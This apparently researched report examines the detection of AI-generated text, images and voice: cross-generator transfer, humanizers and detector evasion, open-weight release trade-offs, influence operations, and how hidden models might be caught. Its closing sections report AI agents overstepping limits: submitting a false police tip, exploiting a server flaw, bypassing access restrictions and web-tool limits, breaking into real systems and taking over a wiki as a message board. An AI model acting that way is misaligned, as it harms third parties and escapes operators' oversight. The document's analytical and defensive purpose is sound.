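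Pangram made the opposite trade-off from the side-by-side classifiers. Version 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts and missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites, but it missed 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Pangram released that version in May 2026 and Muse-Glimmer came out in August, so this is close to a true test on an unseen generator. Release date does not fully explain the misses, because Pangram's miss rate across the 23 versions was not significantly related to it.

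Ren, Raghavan and Garg found that Pangram flagged only 34% of abstracts written by GPT-5.4 as AI-written or AI-assisted just after OpenAI released the model in March 2026. Detection rose sharply after Pangram updated its detector in May. Pangram had reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text in March, and the researchers suggest that their prompts or the length of their texts may explain the difference. Whatever the reason, Pangram improved detection by getting labelled text from GPT-5.4, which it couldn't do for a private model.

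Other tests on models left out of the training data give mixed results. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) reports that its own detector was 89% accurate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 92% on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but 69% on GPT-5. Adding GPT-5 to the training data did not fully fix the problem. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that one classifier missed 23% of GPT-5.2's texts and another, trained on different data, missed 3%.

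A change of subject can affect a detector more than a change of model. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a classifier trained on ChatGPT's answers had an AUC of at least 0.976 on five unseen open models when the questions came from the same collection. Another classifier with the same training scored between 0.50 and 0.61 on a different collection, whichever model had written the answers. Pangram also works less well on mathematical writing. Huang and colleagues found that Pangram 4 caught 32% of frontier models' proofs in text extracted from PDFs, and 66% after they adjusted its threshold.

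### Why language models sound alike

Shared training data does not fully explain transfer. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had both versions of Llama-3-8B continue the opening sentences of human passages. On average, GPTZero gave the base model's text a 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave it 98.8%. For the instruction-tuned version's text, the averages were 30.3% and 17.1%.

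Both versions were trained on the same web pages, so commercial detectors seem to respond mainly to what the later training adds. This may also help explain why Binoculars worked, since its reference model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, had similar later training. The experiment covers only small models and short openings.

Developers also copy each other's style, sometimes by training on another company's output (distillation). Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave chat models a single text and asked which company's model had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including texts from two models released after it. But Opus 5.5 and two other leading models attributed at least 89% of the texts from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both Chinese models, to Claude. These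 misattributions fit Anthropic's accusation that the developers of both models distilled Claude. The three models also described the same dry wit in Kimi K3's and GLM-5.3's texts as in Claude's.

Chat models can also detect AI-written text without special training. In the same study, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully synthetic texts, as many as Pangram 4.1, and flagged one of 9,687 human documents. On stories published or generated after the chat models' training data ended, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on older fiction. One of the researchers works for Pangram, which makes the study's favourable comparison of Gemini with Pangram's product a little more credible.

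A private fine-tune that keeps its parent's assistant style should therefore be about as easy to catch as the parent. A model trained on answers from Claude or GPT to save money will probably pick up their style too. A builder who trains a base model on different material is more likely to avoid detection, perhaps without trying. Meta published Muse-Glimmer's weights and had no obvious reason to hide its output, yet classifiers trained on its predecessors missed almost all of it. Classifiers failed on two of 20 new versions, which is a rough guide to how often this happens with ordinary commercial models, but private builders could make much more unusual choices.

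### Writing made to pass as human

Some builders will try to avoid detection. The simplest tools are "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to make it look human. Jabarian and Imas ran all their synthetic passages through one called StealthGPT. Pangram still missed at most 5% of them for any combination of model and genre, while OriginalityAI missed 2% to 21% and GPTZero missed 26% to 77%. Pangram's researchers report similar robustness in *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), which examines 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. They also trained a model to defeat their own detector, but it failed.

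Newer evidence is less favourable to detectors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that humanizers cut detection by Pangram and GPTZero to near zero on synthetic abstracts. When abstracts from 2013 to 2015 were lightly edited with AI, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero flagged 38%. An author who used AI within the rules could therefore be more likely to be accused than one who disguised a fully synthetic text.

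Ordinary instructions can also help a model avoid detection. Epoch AI showed each model five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these pieces, GPTZero 11% and OriginalityAI 18%. All three detectors missed 5% or less of the fiction but about a quarter or more of the scientific writing. Pangram missed nearly half of Gemini's scientific passages.

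Changing the model itself can weaken detection further. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), researchers trained Llama and Gemma models to prefer a more human style. Average detector performance fell by 5 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of text. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of synthetic text caught by one detector, Mage, fell from 99% to less than 20%. Ren, Raghavan and Garg cite work by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on a single author's writing got past Pangram 97% of the time.

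Using reinforcement learning to reward a model for outputs that detectors pass as human may make its writing duller. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab for evaluating generative language model quality* (2026) reports that the team's model avoided detection mainly by simplifying its language. A builder who needs sophisticated prose might not accept that trade-off.

The altered text usually still differs from human writing. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) reports that models and rewriting tools optimised against detectors keep a recognisable style, which a detector can find by comparing the text with samples of the model's earlier writing. Ren, Raghavan and Garg could separate human from synthetic text almost perfectly, even one sentence at a time, whenever they had training data from the right source. If the two kinds of writing ever became truly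 alike, no method would work. They show that balanced accuracy can't exceed

(1 + TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if human and synthetic text follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.4, the best possible detector would be right 70% of the time.

### Learning from unlabelled text

Ren, Raghavan and Garg propose a way to catch a new generator without labelled samples of its output. A defender takes texts known to be human and a batch of incoming texts of unknown origin. The defender then trains a classifier to label as much of the batch as possible machine-written, while still labelling all the known human texts human. If many texts in the batch come from one model, their shared style separates them from the human texts.

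The researchers tested this in a contest of several rounds, in which one side kept revising its rewriting instructions to evade the other's latest detector. Instructions aimed at Pangram cut its detection rate from 96% to 27%. In the last round, a classifier that learned from the incoming batch caught 99% of the synthetic text, while one trained in the usual way on all earlier rounds caught 49%.

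Looking for patterns across a batch of texts is a promising way for a platform to detect a private generator when it receives thousands of posts from one. It does little against someone who publishes a few articles, because so few texts would not form a pattern in the batch.

The method also needs reliable human text of the same kind, and writing changes over time. Ren, Raghavan and Garg trained ordinary classifiers on abstracts from 2010. The classifiers correctly recognised 86% of human sentences from that year but 73% of those from 2020. A common method for estimating the share of AI-written text gave a figure of 15% for sentences in 2020 abstracts, two years before ChatGPT. Text from after 2022 is hard to verify as human, and the only remedy the researchers know of is to pay people to write it.

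## Does releasing a generator openly help the people who detect fakes?

A detector usually works better when its makers have examples from the generator they want to catch, or from a closely related one. Developers control much of the access to those examples, because they decide who gets a generator's weights and who gets only its output. In 2019, a group of researchers argued that developers who worry about fakes should therefore share their generators. OpenAI, which was holding back a similar model at the time, only partly agreed.

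### Grover and GPT-2

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover, a language model that writes whole news articles, including headlines and authors' names. They then built a detector from the same model by taking its weights from a slightly earlier point in training, adding a final layer that labels an article as human or machine-written, and training it on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 real ones. This detector was 92% accurate on articles from the largest Grover model, which has 1.5 billion weights. The best of the other detectors was 73% accurate according to the paper's abstract and 70% according to its detailed results.

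*Defending Against Neural Fake News* concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, though none of the rival detectors was as large as the largest Grover. It also concluded that if developers kept generators private, there would be "little recourse against adversarial attacks". The table shows accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50%.

| Detector built on | Articles from the 355-million-weight Grover | Articles from the 1.5-billion-weight Grover |
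|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5 billion weights | 98.7 | 91.6 |
| Grover, 355 million | 91.0 | 79.5 |
| BERT, 340 million | 78.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 77.2 | 70.1 |

At roughly equal size, Grover led the best rival by 12 points on the smaller generator's articles and 9 points on the larger one's. Some of that lead may come from subject matter, because Grover was trained only on news, while GPT-2 was trained on general web pages.

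Zellers and his colleagues suggest a reason why a generator is good at spotting itself. At each step, Grover considers only the likeliest next words, enough to make up, say, 96% of the total probability, and never uses the remaining tail of unlikely words. People do use them. If a person's words followed Grover's probabilities exactly, the chance that a passage of n words contained nothing from the tail would be

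pⁿ

where p is the share of probability that Grover keeps. For 200 words and p = 0.96, that is about 0.03%. A detector that knew exactly which words were in the tail would therefore rarely confuse the two kinds of text, and only someone with the weights can work that out exactly. A forger can keep the tail, but then the text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer, which also gives it away. Detection was hardest when Grover kept between 94% and 98%.

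OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 suggests otherwise. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how the company announced four versions in February 2019 but published only the smallest, for fear that people would use the others for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. OpenAI published the rest in May, August and November. In May it also published text samples from all four, six months before the weights of the largest.

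The company's most accurate detector was built on RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. RoBERTa differs from GPT-2 in its design and in how it splits text into pieces. After training on GPT-2's output, the detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest version of GPT-2, and it consistently beat detectors of the same size built on GPT-2. Detector makers therefore needed plenty of GPT-2's text but not its weights.

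People building detectors needed text from the right version of GPT-2. A detector trained on the smallest version was 99% accurate on that model but only 79% on the largest, while one trained on the largest scored 96% or more on all four versions. Publishing samples from the most capable model was therefore more useful to them than publishing the weights of a weaker one.

Solaiman and colleagues agreed with the Grover team that releasing a generator helps detection, but replied that it also enables misuse and that the defences can fail. To imitate a forger, they trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews. The accuracy of a simple test based on the original model's word probabilities fell from 83–85% to 76% on the new output. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's partners, trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that Grover, without further training, caught only a small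 percentage of the output. But Grover almost never flagged human writing, so the researchers argue that flagging even one or two percent of the posts from one network of accounts would be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

### How far do samples go?

The public can also buy samples from closed generators, so the case for releasing weights depends on what the weights add beyond samples. Samples have become more useful because some detectors can now learn to recognize a new generator's output from a handful of images.

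*Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (Álvarez Urueña, 2025) uses a simple version of the idea. A network first learns to turn pictures into lists of numbers, so that pictures from the same source are close together. To add new generators, the defender stores 150 labelled images per class, and the detector gives each new picture the most common label among its nearest stored neighbours. Average accuracy on generators the network had not been trained on was 91.3%, 5.2 percentage points above earlier methods.

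Some detectors can adapt to a new generator using only a few of its images. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection*, note that collecting enough pictures from online services is often too expensive or impossible. With ten images from the unseen generator, their detector beat the previous best average accuracy on GenImage by 11.6 points. In *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026), a detector that had seen five samples from each of eight recent generators, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and xAI's Grok, correctly labelled 94.5% of their fake faces on average. That figure covers only fakes, so it doesn't reflect any increase in false alarms.

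The hardest of these tests, in *Fleet* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers 64 generators, 20 of them closed. A detector with nearly perfect scores on GenImage could be right on as few as 0.12% of images from Google's Nano Banana Pro. The paper's own method sorts a picture's features into several channels, some mostly for real pictures and some mostly for synthetic ones. Further training on samples from a new generator steers them away from the channels for real pictures while changing little else. Training on ten images from ByteDance's closed Seedream 4.0 raised accuracy on that generator from 20.4% to 73.1%. This is a large gain from a few cents' worth of images, although the detector still got more than a quarter wrong.

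Fresh samples also stop a detector from going out of date. BitMind, a detection company, runs a competition in which some participants supply new synthetic media and others submit detectors. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's detector on files from generators that the oldest version had not been trained on. AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The newer versions may have trained on output from some of those generators, as the system intends, so the gain is not evidence about generators nobody can sample. Miyachi and Uys both work for BitMind, but they also report that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the video detector caught only 24% of the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024, the collection of files that people had flagged online.

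### What weights add

Samples show detector developers the traces a generator leaves in its output, and weights let them study how those traces arise. With a released decoder, they can also make a matching synthetic copy of any photograph, which they can't do with only samples from a closed service. Weights also let them test the changes a forger might make. The Middlebury researchers, for example, trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and measured how much detection suffered. With only samples, they would have had to wait for a forger's version to appear.

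Open release also gives detectors more varied training data. Park and Owens found that detectors transfer better after training on many hobbyist versions of open generators. But those generators were already open, so this benefit doesn't depend on any particular company releasing its newest model.

Open release can also help detectors catch private generators that reuse the released components. In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a speech generator, and published some clips. Khoury (2023), in *Exposing the Truth About Zero-Day Deepfake Attacks*, reports that a detector from Pindrop, a company that sells voice-fraud protection, caught 90% of the 123 public samples without having trained on Voicebox. Voicebox turned its internal description of speech into sound with HiFi-GAN, an existing open component, and Pindrop's training data included three variants of HiFi-GAN. After training on the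 few public clips, the detector was more than 99% accurate, but Khoury measured this on a different collection of about 200,000 files, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Khoury, a vice-president at Pindrop, argues that a forger would have to build a speech generator from new components to escape the detector. If so, releasing a good component helps defenders catch private generators whose builders adopt it to save money, much as a shared decoder helps them catch image generators. The component also makes those private generators cheaper to build.

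### What a developer can do alone

A company can build a detector for its own generator without releasing the generator. OpenAI had the weights of its closed image generator DALL·E 3 and could produce as many samples as it liked. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops industry guidelines, OpenAI (2024) reported that an early version of its classifier was more than 99% accurate at identifying unaltered DALL·E images, and more than 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping, resizing and JPEG compression.

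OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) describes a classifier that caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It flagged only 5% to 10% of images from other AI models. OpenAI designed the classifier to recognise DALL·E 3 images, so flagging another company's image counts as a mistake. The classifier flagged other generators' images at least ten times as often as genuine ones, so it had learned to detect something that generators share, but it missed far too many of their images to be used as a general detector.

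This shows how well a defender can do with complete access to one generator, but also why that access can't replace training data from many generators. If every company built a detector for its own generator, a fact-checker could ask each company about a suspicious file, as with watermarks. But a forger's own generator would have no such detector, and if it resembled the other models in OpenAI's test, a classifier built for DALL·E 3 would miss nine in ten of its images.

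### What release gives forgers

A company that runs a closed generator can refuse requests, keep records and mark its output. A forger who downloads an open generator's weights can switch off filters, skip a separate watermarking step and fine-tune the generator in private.

Such fine-tuning has become easy. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable versions of image models intended to depict identifiable people on two sites where people share such models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most of the makers had used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. This takes as few as 20 pictures of the person, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Of the 2,000 versions the paper examined more closely, 96% targeted women, and many descriptions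 indicated that the makers wanted sexual images.

The researchers counted models without generating pictures, so they do not know how many fakes people made. They also missed models shared in private communities. But people created deepfake models faster after the open generator Flux was released in August 2024, which is fairly direct evidence that a new open model adds to misuse. Detection does little for many victims of deepfakes, because a sexual image can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

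A forger can also test fakes offline before publishing any. Suppose a detector misses 15% of a generator's fakes. A forger who makes ten versions of a picture, checks each with a copy of the detector and keeps any that pass will have at least one usable fake with a probability of

1 − 0.85¹⁰

or about 80%, if each version has an independent chance of passing. Closed generators allow this too, but the forger has to pay for every attempt, and the company can notice hundreds of similar requests. With weights, the forger can go further and train the generator to avoid the detector. Selecting the best fakes doesn't always work, though. Zellers and his colleagues tried something similar with long news articles and found that it didn't work well.

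Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose weighing the effects of a publication by asking how much it adds to what attackers and defenders would have anyway, whether each side can use it, and whether a good defence exists and can spread. Publication most helps people who have enough skill to apply the work but not enough to produce it themselves.

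By the Grover team's estimate, anyone with about $35,000 could have built a model as good as Grover. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers argues that a serious adversary would train something larger, so withholding the weights would mostly hold back researchers. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some states might manage without publication, but warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers. Someone who makes a fake of a classmate could never have built Stable Diffusion, so its release greatly increases what that person can do. Among defenders, large platforms employ their own AI researchers and might have worked out the defence without help, so universities and small detection companies probably gain more from a release.

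Shevlane and Dafoe also worry that detection may be impractical even when it is possible. Criminals once used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. To stop such calls with a detector, somebody would have to monitor ordinary calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. People's trust in a familiar voice is also harder to fix than a software flaw, which a company can patch with an update. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

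Leotta and colleagues make a narrower argument for publishing their collection of synthetic videos. All eight generators behind it are already public, so an attacker can produce equally good videos without the collection, while defenders gain a test set. This is a sound reason to share samples from public generators, but not to release a generator that isn't yet public. If each developer reasons that its own model is harmless because others are already open, open models as a whole can become much more useful to forgers, even though no single release seemed important. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore suggest that researchers ask which policy they would want everyone to follow.

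### How many extra fakes would cancel the benefit?

An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose forgers put out 1,000 fakes from private generators. Detectors miss 400 of them if a company keeps its similar generator closed, and 200 if it releases the weights, because detector makers learn from the released model. Release also leads people to make N additional fakes, and detectors miss 15% of those.

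1. Release prevents 400 − 200 = 200 missed fakes.
2. It adds 0.15 × N missed fakes.
3. The two are equal when N = 200 / 0.15, or about 1,330.

Releasing a generator openly is a net benefit only if it leads to fewer than about 1,330 new fakes for every 1,000 made with private generators. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Private fakes missed without release | Private fakes missed with release | New fakes missed | Break-even number of new fakes |
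|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 200 | 15% | 1,333 |
| Samples alone already cut misses to 250 | 250 | 200 | 15% | 333 |
| Forgers test new fakes against the detectors | 400 | 200 | 50% | 400 |
| Private builders use an unrelated design | 400 | 380 | 15% | 133 |

The second row matters most for companies that already sell access to their generators. Detector makers can buy samples from them, so releasing the weights helps only if it improves detectors more than those samples do. Some detectors learn a lot from ten images, so the extra improvement may be small. The case for release is stronger when nobody can otherwise obtain a model's output.

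The 1,000 should include only private fakes that would have been made without the release. Fakes from a secretly fine-tuned copy of the released generator exist only because of the release, so they belong among the new ones, and catching them shouldn't count as a benefit of release. Good detection of private Stable Diffusion variants is therefore weaker evidence for open release than it first appears.

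The sum unrealistically treats every missed fake as equally harmful. One convincing video from a government could do more damage than thousands of crude pictures, and someone who puts a high value on catching that video would accept a larger N. But a company can't recall published weights, so the number of new fakes can keep growing for years, while the help to detectors fades as private builders move to other designs.

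N could grow quickly. If only one in a thousand of the 15 million downloads that Hawkins and colleagues counted had led to a single extra fake, there would have been 15,000 extra fakes. On the first set of assumptions, release would then have been a net benefit only if forgers had also put out more than 11,250 private fakes that the released models helped to catch. This illustrates the possible size of the problem and is not an estimate, because the download count covers all releases and some of the people who downloaded a model would have found another way to make a fake.

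### Sharing less than the weights

Developers can give detector makers much of the benefit of open release without publishing everything. In 2019, the Grover team published its smaller models and shared the weights of the largest with more than 30 research teams that applied. OpenAI signed agreements that gave four organisations either GPT-2 itself or a secure way to sample from it. One of them, the University of Texas at Austin, examined how detection changed after fine-tuning, which can't be studied using only samples from the unmodified model.

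In The Gradient, Zellers says that checking every applicant took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules alone. He also doubted the compromise of letting researchers query a model only through a restricted interface, because it would either fail to stop misuse or get in the way of defensive research. This objection is weaker for detection now that a few samples can help so much, but it still applies to anyone who wants to study private fine-tunes. Weights can also leak before a staged release is over, as Stable Diffusion's did after 12 days. Solaiman writes that substantial research into a system's social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years.

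Another option is to give detector makers samples before the launch. Nvidia withheld the voice-cloning feature of its Magpie speech generator in 2025 while it worked on safeguards, and confirms that it gave Pindrop early access. Shahbuddin (2025) reports in *Pindrop Collaborates with NVIDIA to Protect Against Unauthorized Voice Cloning* that Pindrop's detector caught just over 90% of the synthetic clips at first, partly because it had trained on generators of similar design. Pindrop then generated 8,000 more five-second clips and added noise and compression like that in call centres and video meetings. After retraining, accuracy was 99.2%.

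These are Pindrop's own figures. Shahbuddin reports a "false accept rate" below 1% and defines it as the share of synthetic clips that pass as genuine, which can't be right if the detector missed up to a tenth of them. He may have meant the share of genuine clips that the detector flagged. Still, the exercise is a good model for other companies, because detector makers had time to adapt before customers could clone voices, and Nvidia did not have to publish the weights.

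Other detection companies have similar arrangements. Reality Defender says its partners let it analyse generators before release, and ElevenLabs' *Advancing AI Safety with Reality Defender* describes its partnership with ElevenLabs, which makes a closed voice generator. Neither company reports a measured improvement in detection. Agreements like these can also leave out universities and smaller detection companies, which have less to offer in return. Publishing a labelled set of samples, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, gives them all the same access and gives forgers little they could use to make new fakes.

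Sharing the detector instead could help forgers evade detection, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged when OpenAI published its GPT-2 detector. Shevlane and Dafoe cite further work by the Grover team as one reason not to make detectors freely available. In that work, articles that had already passed the detector were harder to catch until it was trained on many of them.

OpenAI was more cautious with its DALL·E 3 classifier. In July 2023 it had withdrawn a public detector for AI-written text because its accuracy was low and people might rely on it for important decisions despite the warnings. To make the image classifier harder to evade, OpenAI restricted access and invited research laboratories and journalism non-profits to apply. This makes it harder for forgers to test their fakes, but a local newspaper or a person accused of faking a photograph cannot use the tool.

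## Could anyone detect the output of a hidden or misaligned model?

Sharing samples, weights or a detector requires a willing developer. Developers of hidden generators may be unwilling, and a willing developer sometimes doesn't know what its own model has done. The table separates four cases by who holds the evidence.

| Case | Who holds the weights and logs | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
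| A laboratory's unreleased model | The laboratory | The company's earlier public models, and any output it publishes |
| A private fine-tune run by a state or criminal group | The group | The public parent model, and the group's published output without labels |
| A model trained from scratch in secret | The builder | Unlabelled output |
| A model that acts against its operator's wishes | The operator | Often the same model, through the operator's ordinary service |

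Of these, only laboratories and operators have a reason to watermark their models' output and keep the key.

### Models that stay inside a laboratory

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the two companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, including one about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies do that, nobody outside will be able to buy samples from those models.

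Some output from unreleased models still becomes public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of other problems. Detector makers could collect these proofs as samples from a known source, but Pangram is weak on mathematical writing, and people may have edited the proofs before publication. Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face. Their output there was presumably mostly commands and network requests, which text detectors aren't built to score.

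For ordinary prose, Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers usually recognised a company's later models when trained on text from its earlier ones, so they would probably also catch an unreleased model that had the usual assistant training. Commercial detectors would probably miss a base model, because they respond mainly to the effects of assistant training.

The laboratory itself can do much better by training a classifier on its own samples, as OpenAI did for DALL·E 3. It would need that classifier if somebody stole the weights, because its logs would not include output that the thief generated on other computers.

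### A propaganda network with its own language model

CopyCop is a Russian influence network that publishes fake news sites. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future counts more than 300 sites that the network set up between January and September 2025. Its analysts think John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the Washington Post and the US Treasury, the GRU also pays for his language-model servers.

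The analysts had four main clues that the network runs its own model instead of renting one:

1. An article on a fake American news site contained a chatbot's reply to a request to rewrite a text. The reply gave the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training data, as January 2023.
2. In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan displayed a login page for Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models.
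3. In an interview with French television, Dougan showed a script that used Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer.
4. At a round table in Moscow, Dougan complained that no model was very good at promoting Russian news. He mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama and said he had asked TASS, the state news agency, for articles to fine-tune models on.

All of this came from what the operators themselves revealed, not from a detector. Recorded Future also used other kinds of evidence to link the network to Russia in 2024. The sites used Russian hosting and overlapping security certificates, and known Russian influence outlets amplified their articles, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*.

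The evidence for which model was used is weaker. Recorded Future names two uncensored versions of Llama, each with eight billion parameters, as likely candidates. It chose them because they are the most popular of their kind and because their base model's knowledge cutoff, March 2023, is close to the date in the leaked reply. But models often misstate their own cutoff, and the analysts call the base model Llama 3 in one place and Llama 3.1 in another.

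Researchers could test the match, because anyone can download both candidates. CopyCop mostly rewrites articles from real news outlets, so a researcher could find the originals, have each candidate rewrite them, train a classifier on the rewrites and score CopyCop's versions. This would be the text equivalent of making training fakes by running photographs through a known decoder. If Dougan did fine-tune the model on TASS articles, the match would be less exact.

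The network's size would also help detection. It published more than 19,000 articles a month in 2024, and a classifier can learn a generator's style from a batch that large without labels. Leaked replies are less dependable evidence, because a more careful operator could find them with a simple text search before publishing. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals also makes it worse at following instructions, which would explain the errors.

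### Similar operations on a rented model

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had shut down two influence operations that used ChatGPT. Investigators had evidence from OpenAI's logs, which nobody has for CopyCop. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Iranian operation "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to real publications. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles.

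*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites as evidence that the accounts appeared to originate in Iran and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. The operators wrote most of their prompts in Persian and used ChatGPT to polish articles, prepare pitches to editors, draft internal reports and write batches of social media comments. OpenAI presumably matched this material to the published articles. In 2024, it similarly traced comments written with ChatGPT to another Iranian operation's fake personas, more than a dozen on X and one on Instagram (OpenAI, *Operation “STORM-2035”*, 2024). Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account had an Iranian connection.

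Antoniuk does not report what first drew OpenAI's attention to the accounts, so the evidence shows how the company worked out what the operation was, but not how it noticed it. The logs also had limits, since according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI told reporters that the activity resembled a commercial campaign for hire but did not name the people behind it.

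*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes a Russian operation whose operators used ChatGPT to write reports about pay, hiring and dismissals at a supposed Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center. OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably ran the think tank rather than just observing it. The operators' updates to their bosses also revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

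If CopyCop's operators discussed such matters with their own model, the records would be on servers that the GRU pays for. Moving from a rented model to a self-hosted one therefore hides the most useful evidence from investigators, even if the writing is just as easy to detect. Dougan said he wanted models without Western bias, so this secrecy may be a side effect.

### Models trained in secret

Any prediction about a language model trained from scratch in secret has to be inferred from public models. Dougan called for models trained from a Russian perspective, but he seems to have used Llama instead, presumably because adapting an existing model is much cheaper.

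A wealthy state could avoid the shortcuts that make detection easier, such as training on another company's answers or reusing a public decoder. It could collect its own training data, write its own examples of good answers and train its own decoder. Existing detectors might then miss its model's output as badly as Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers missed Muse-Glimmer's.

Investigators might do better to look for the project that built a hidden model than for the model's output. Training a large model takes chips, electricity and skilled staff, so suppliers and former employees may know about it. Finding the project wouldn't reveal which texts or pictures the model had made, but it could lead investigators to samples of its output.

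### When the operator doesn't know

An operator can also lose track of what its own model does. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a publicly available model, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form and indicated it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

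The police learned of this only 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They then searched the site's records and found the tip, which had been marked as spam and had never reached them.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four types of incident. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic says the real-world effects were minimal. Apart from the forms, most of these actions leave little prose for a text detector to score.

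Anthropic had already learned how easily it could miss such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The company found the incidents in three steps:

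1. It searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents.
2. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, staff discovered a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.
3. They widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

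Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, so false alarms are as much of a problem here as on a platform where almost every video is real. If Claude had wrongly escalated one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to read about 9,200 to find four incidents. Anthropic had the transcript of the January incident all along, but the incident stayed hidden for seven months because nobody had realised that those tests were connected to the internet.

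An outside tester can keep its own records of what a model does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Because the institute ran the tests itself, it could publish its findings in August, more than two months before Anthropic published its analysis.

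According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September that a swarm of its agents had taken over DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki, and used it as their own message board. Visitors could presumably have read the messages, and a good detector might have labelled them synthetic. But many people post machine-written text on wikis, so the label wouldn't have shown that agents were using the site without permission.

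### Synthetic does not mean misaligned

A detector estimates where a file came from. It does not estimate what the file is for, or whether anyone authorised it. How useful a "synthetic" label is for finding misbehaving models depends on how much other synthetic material there is. Suppose a perfect detector flags every synthetic message that a website receives and nothing else. Every message from a misbehaving model is synthetic, so

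P(misbehaving | flagged) = P(misbehaving) / P(synthetic)

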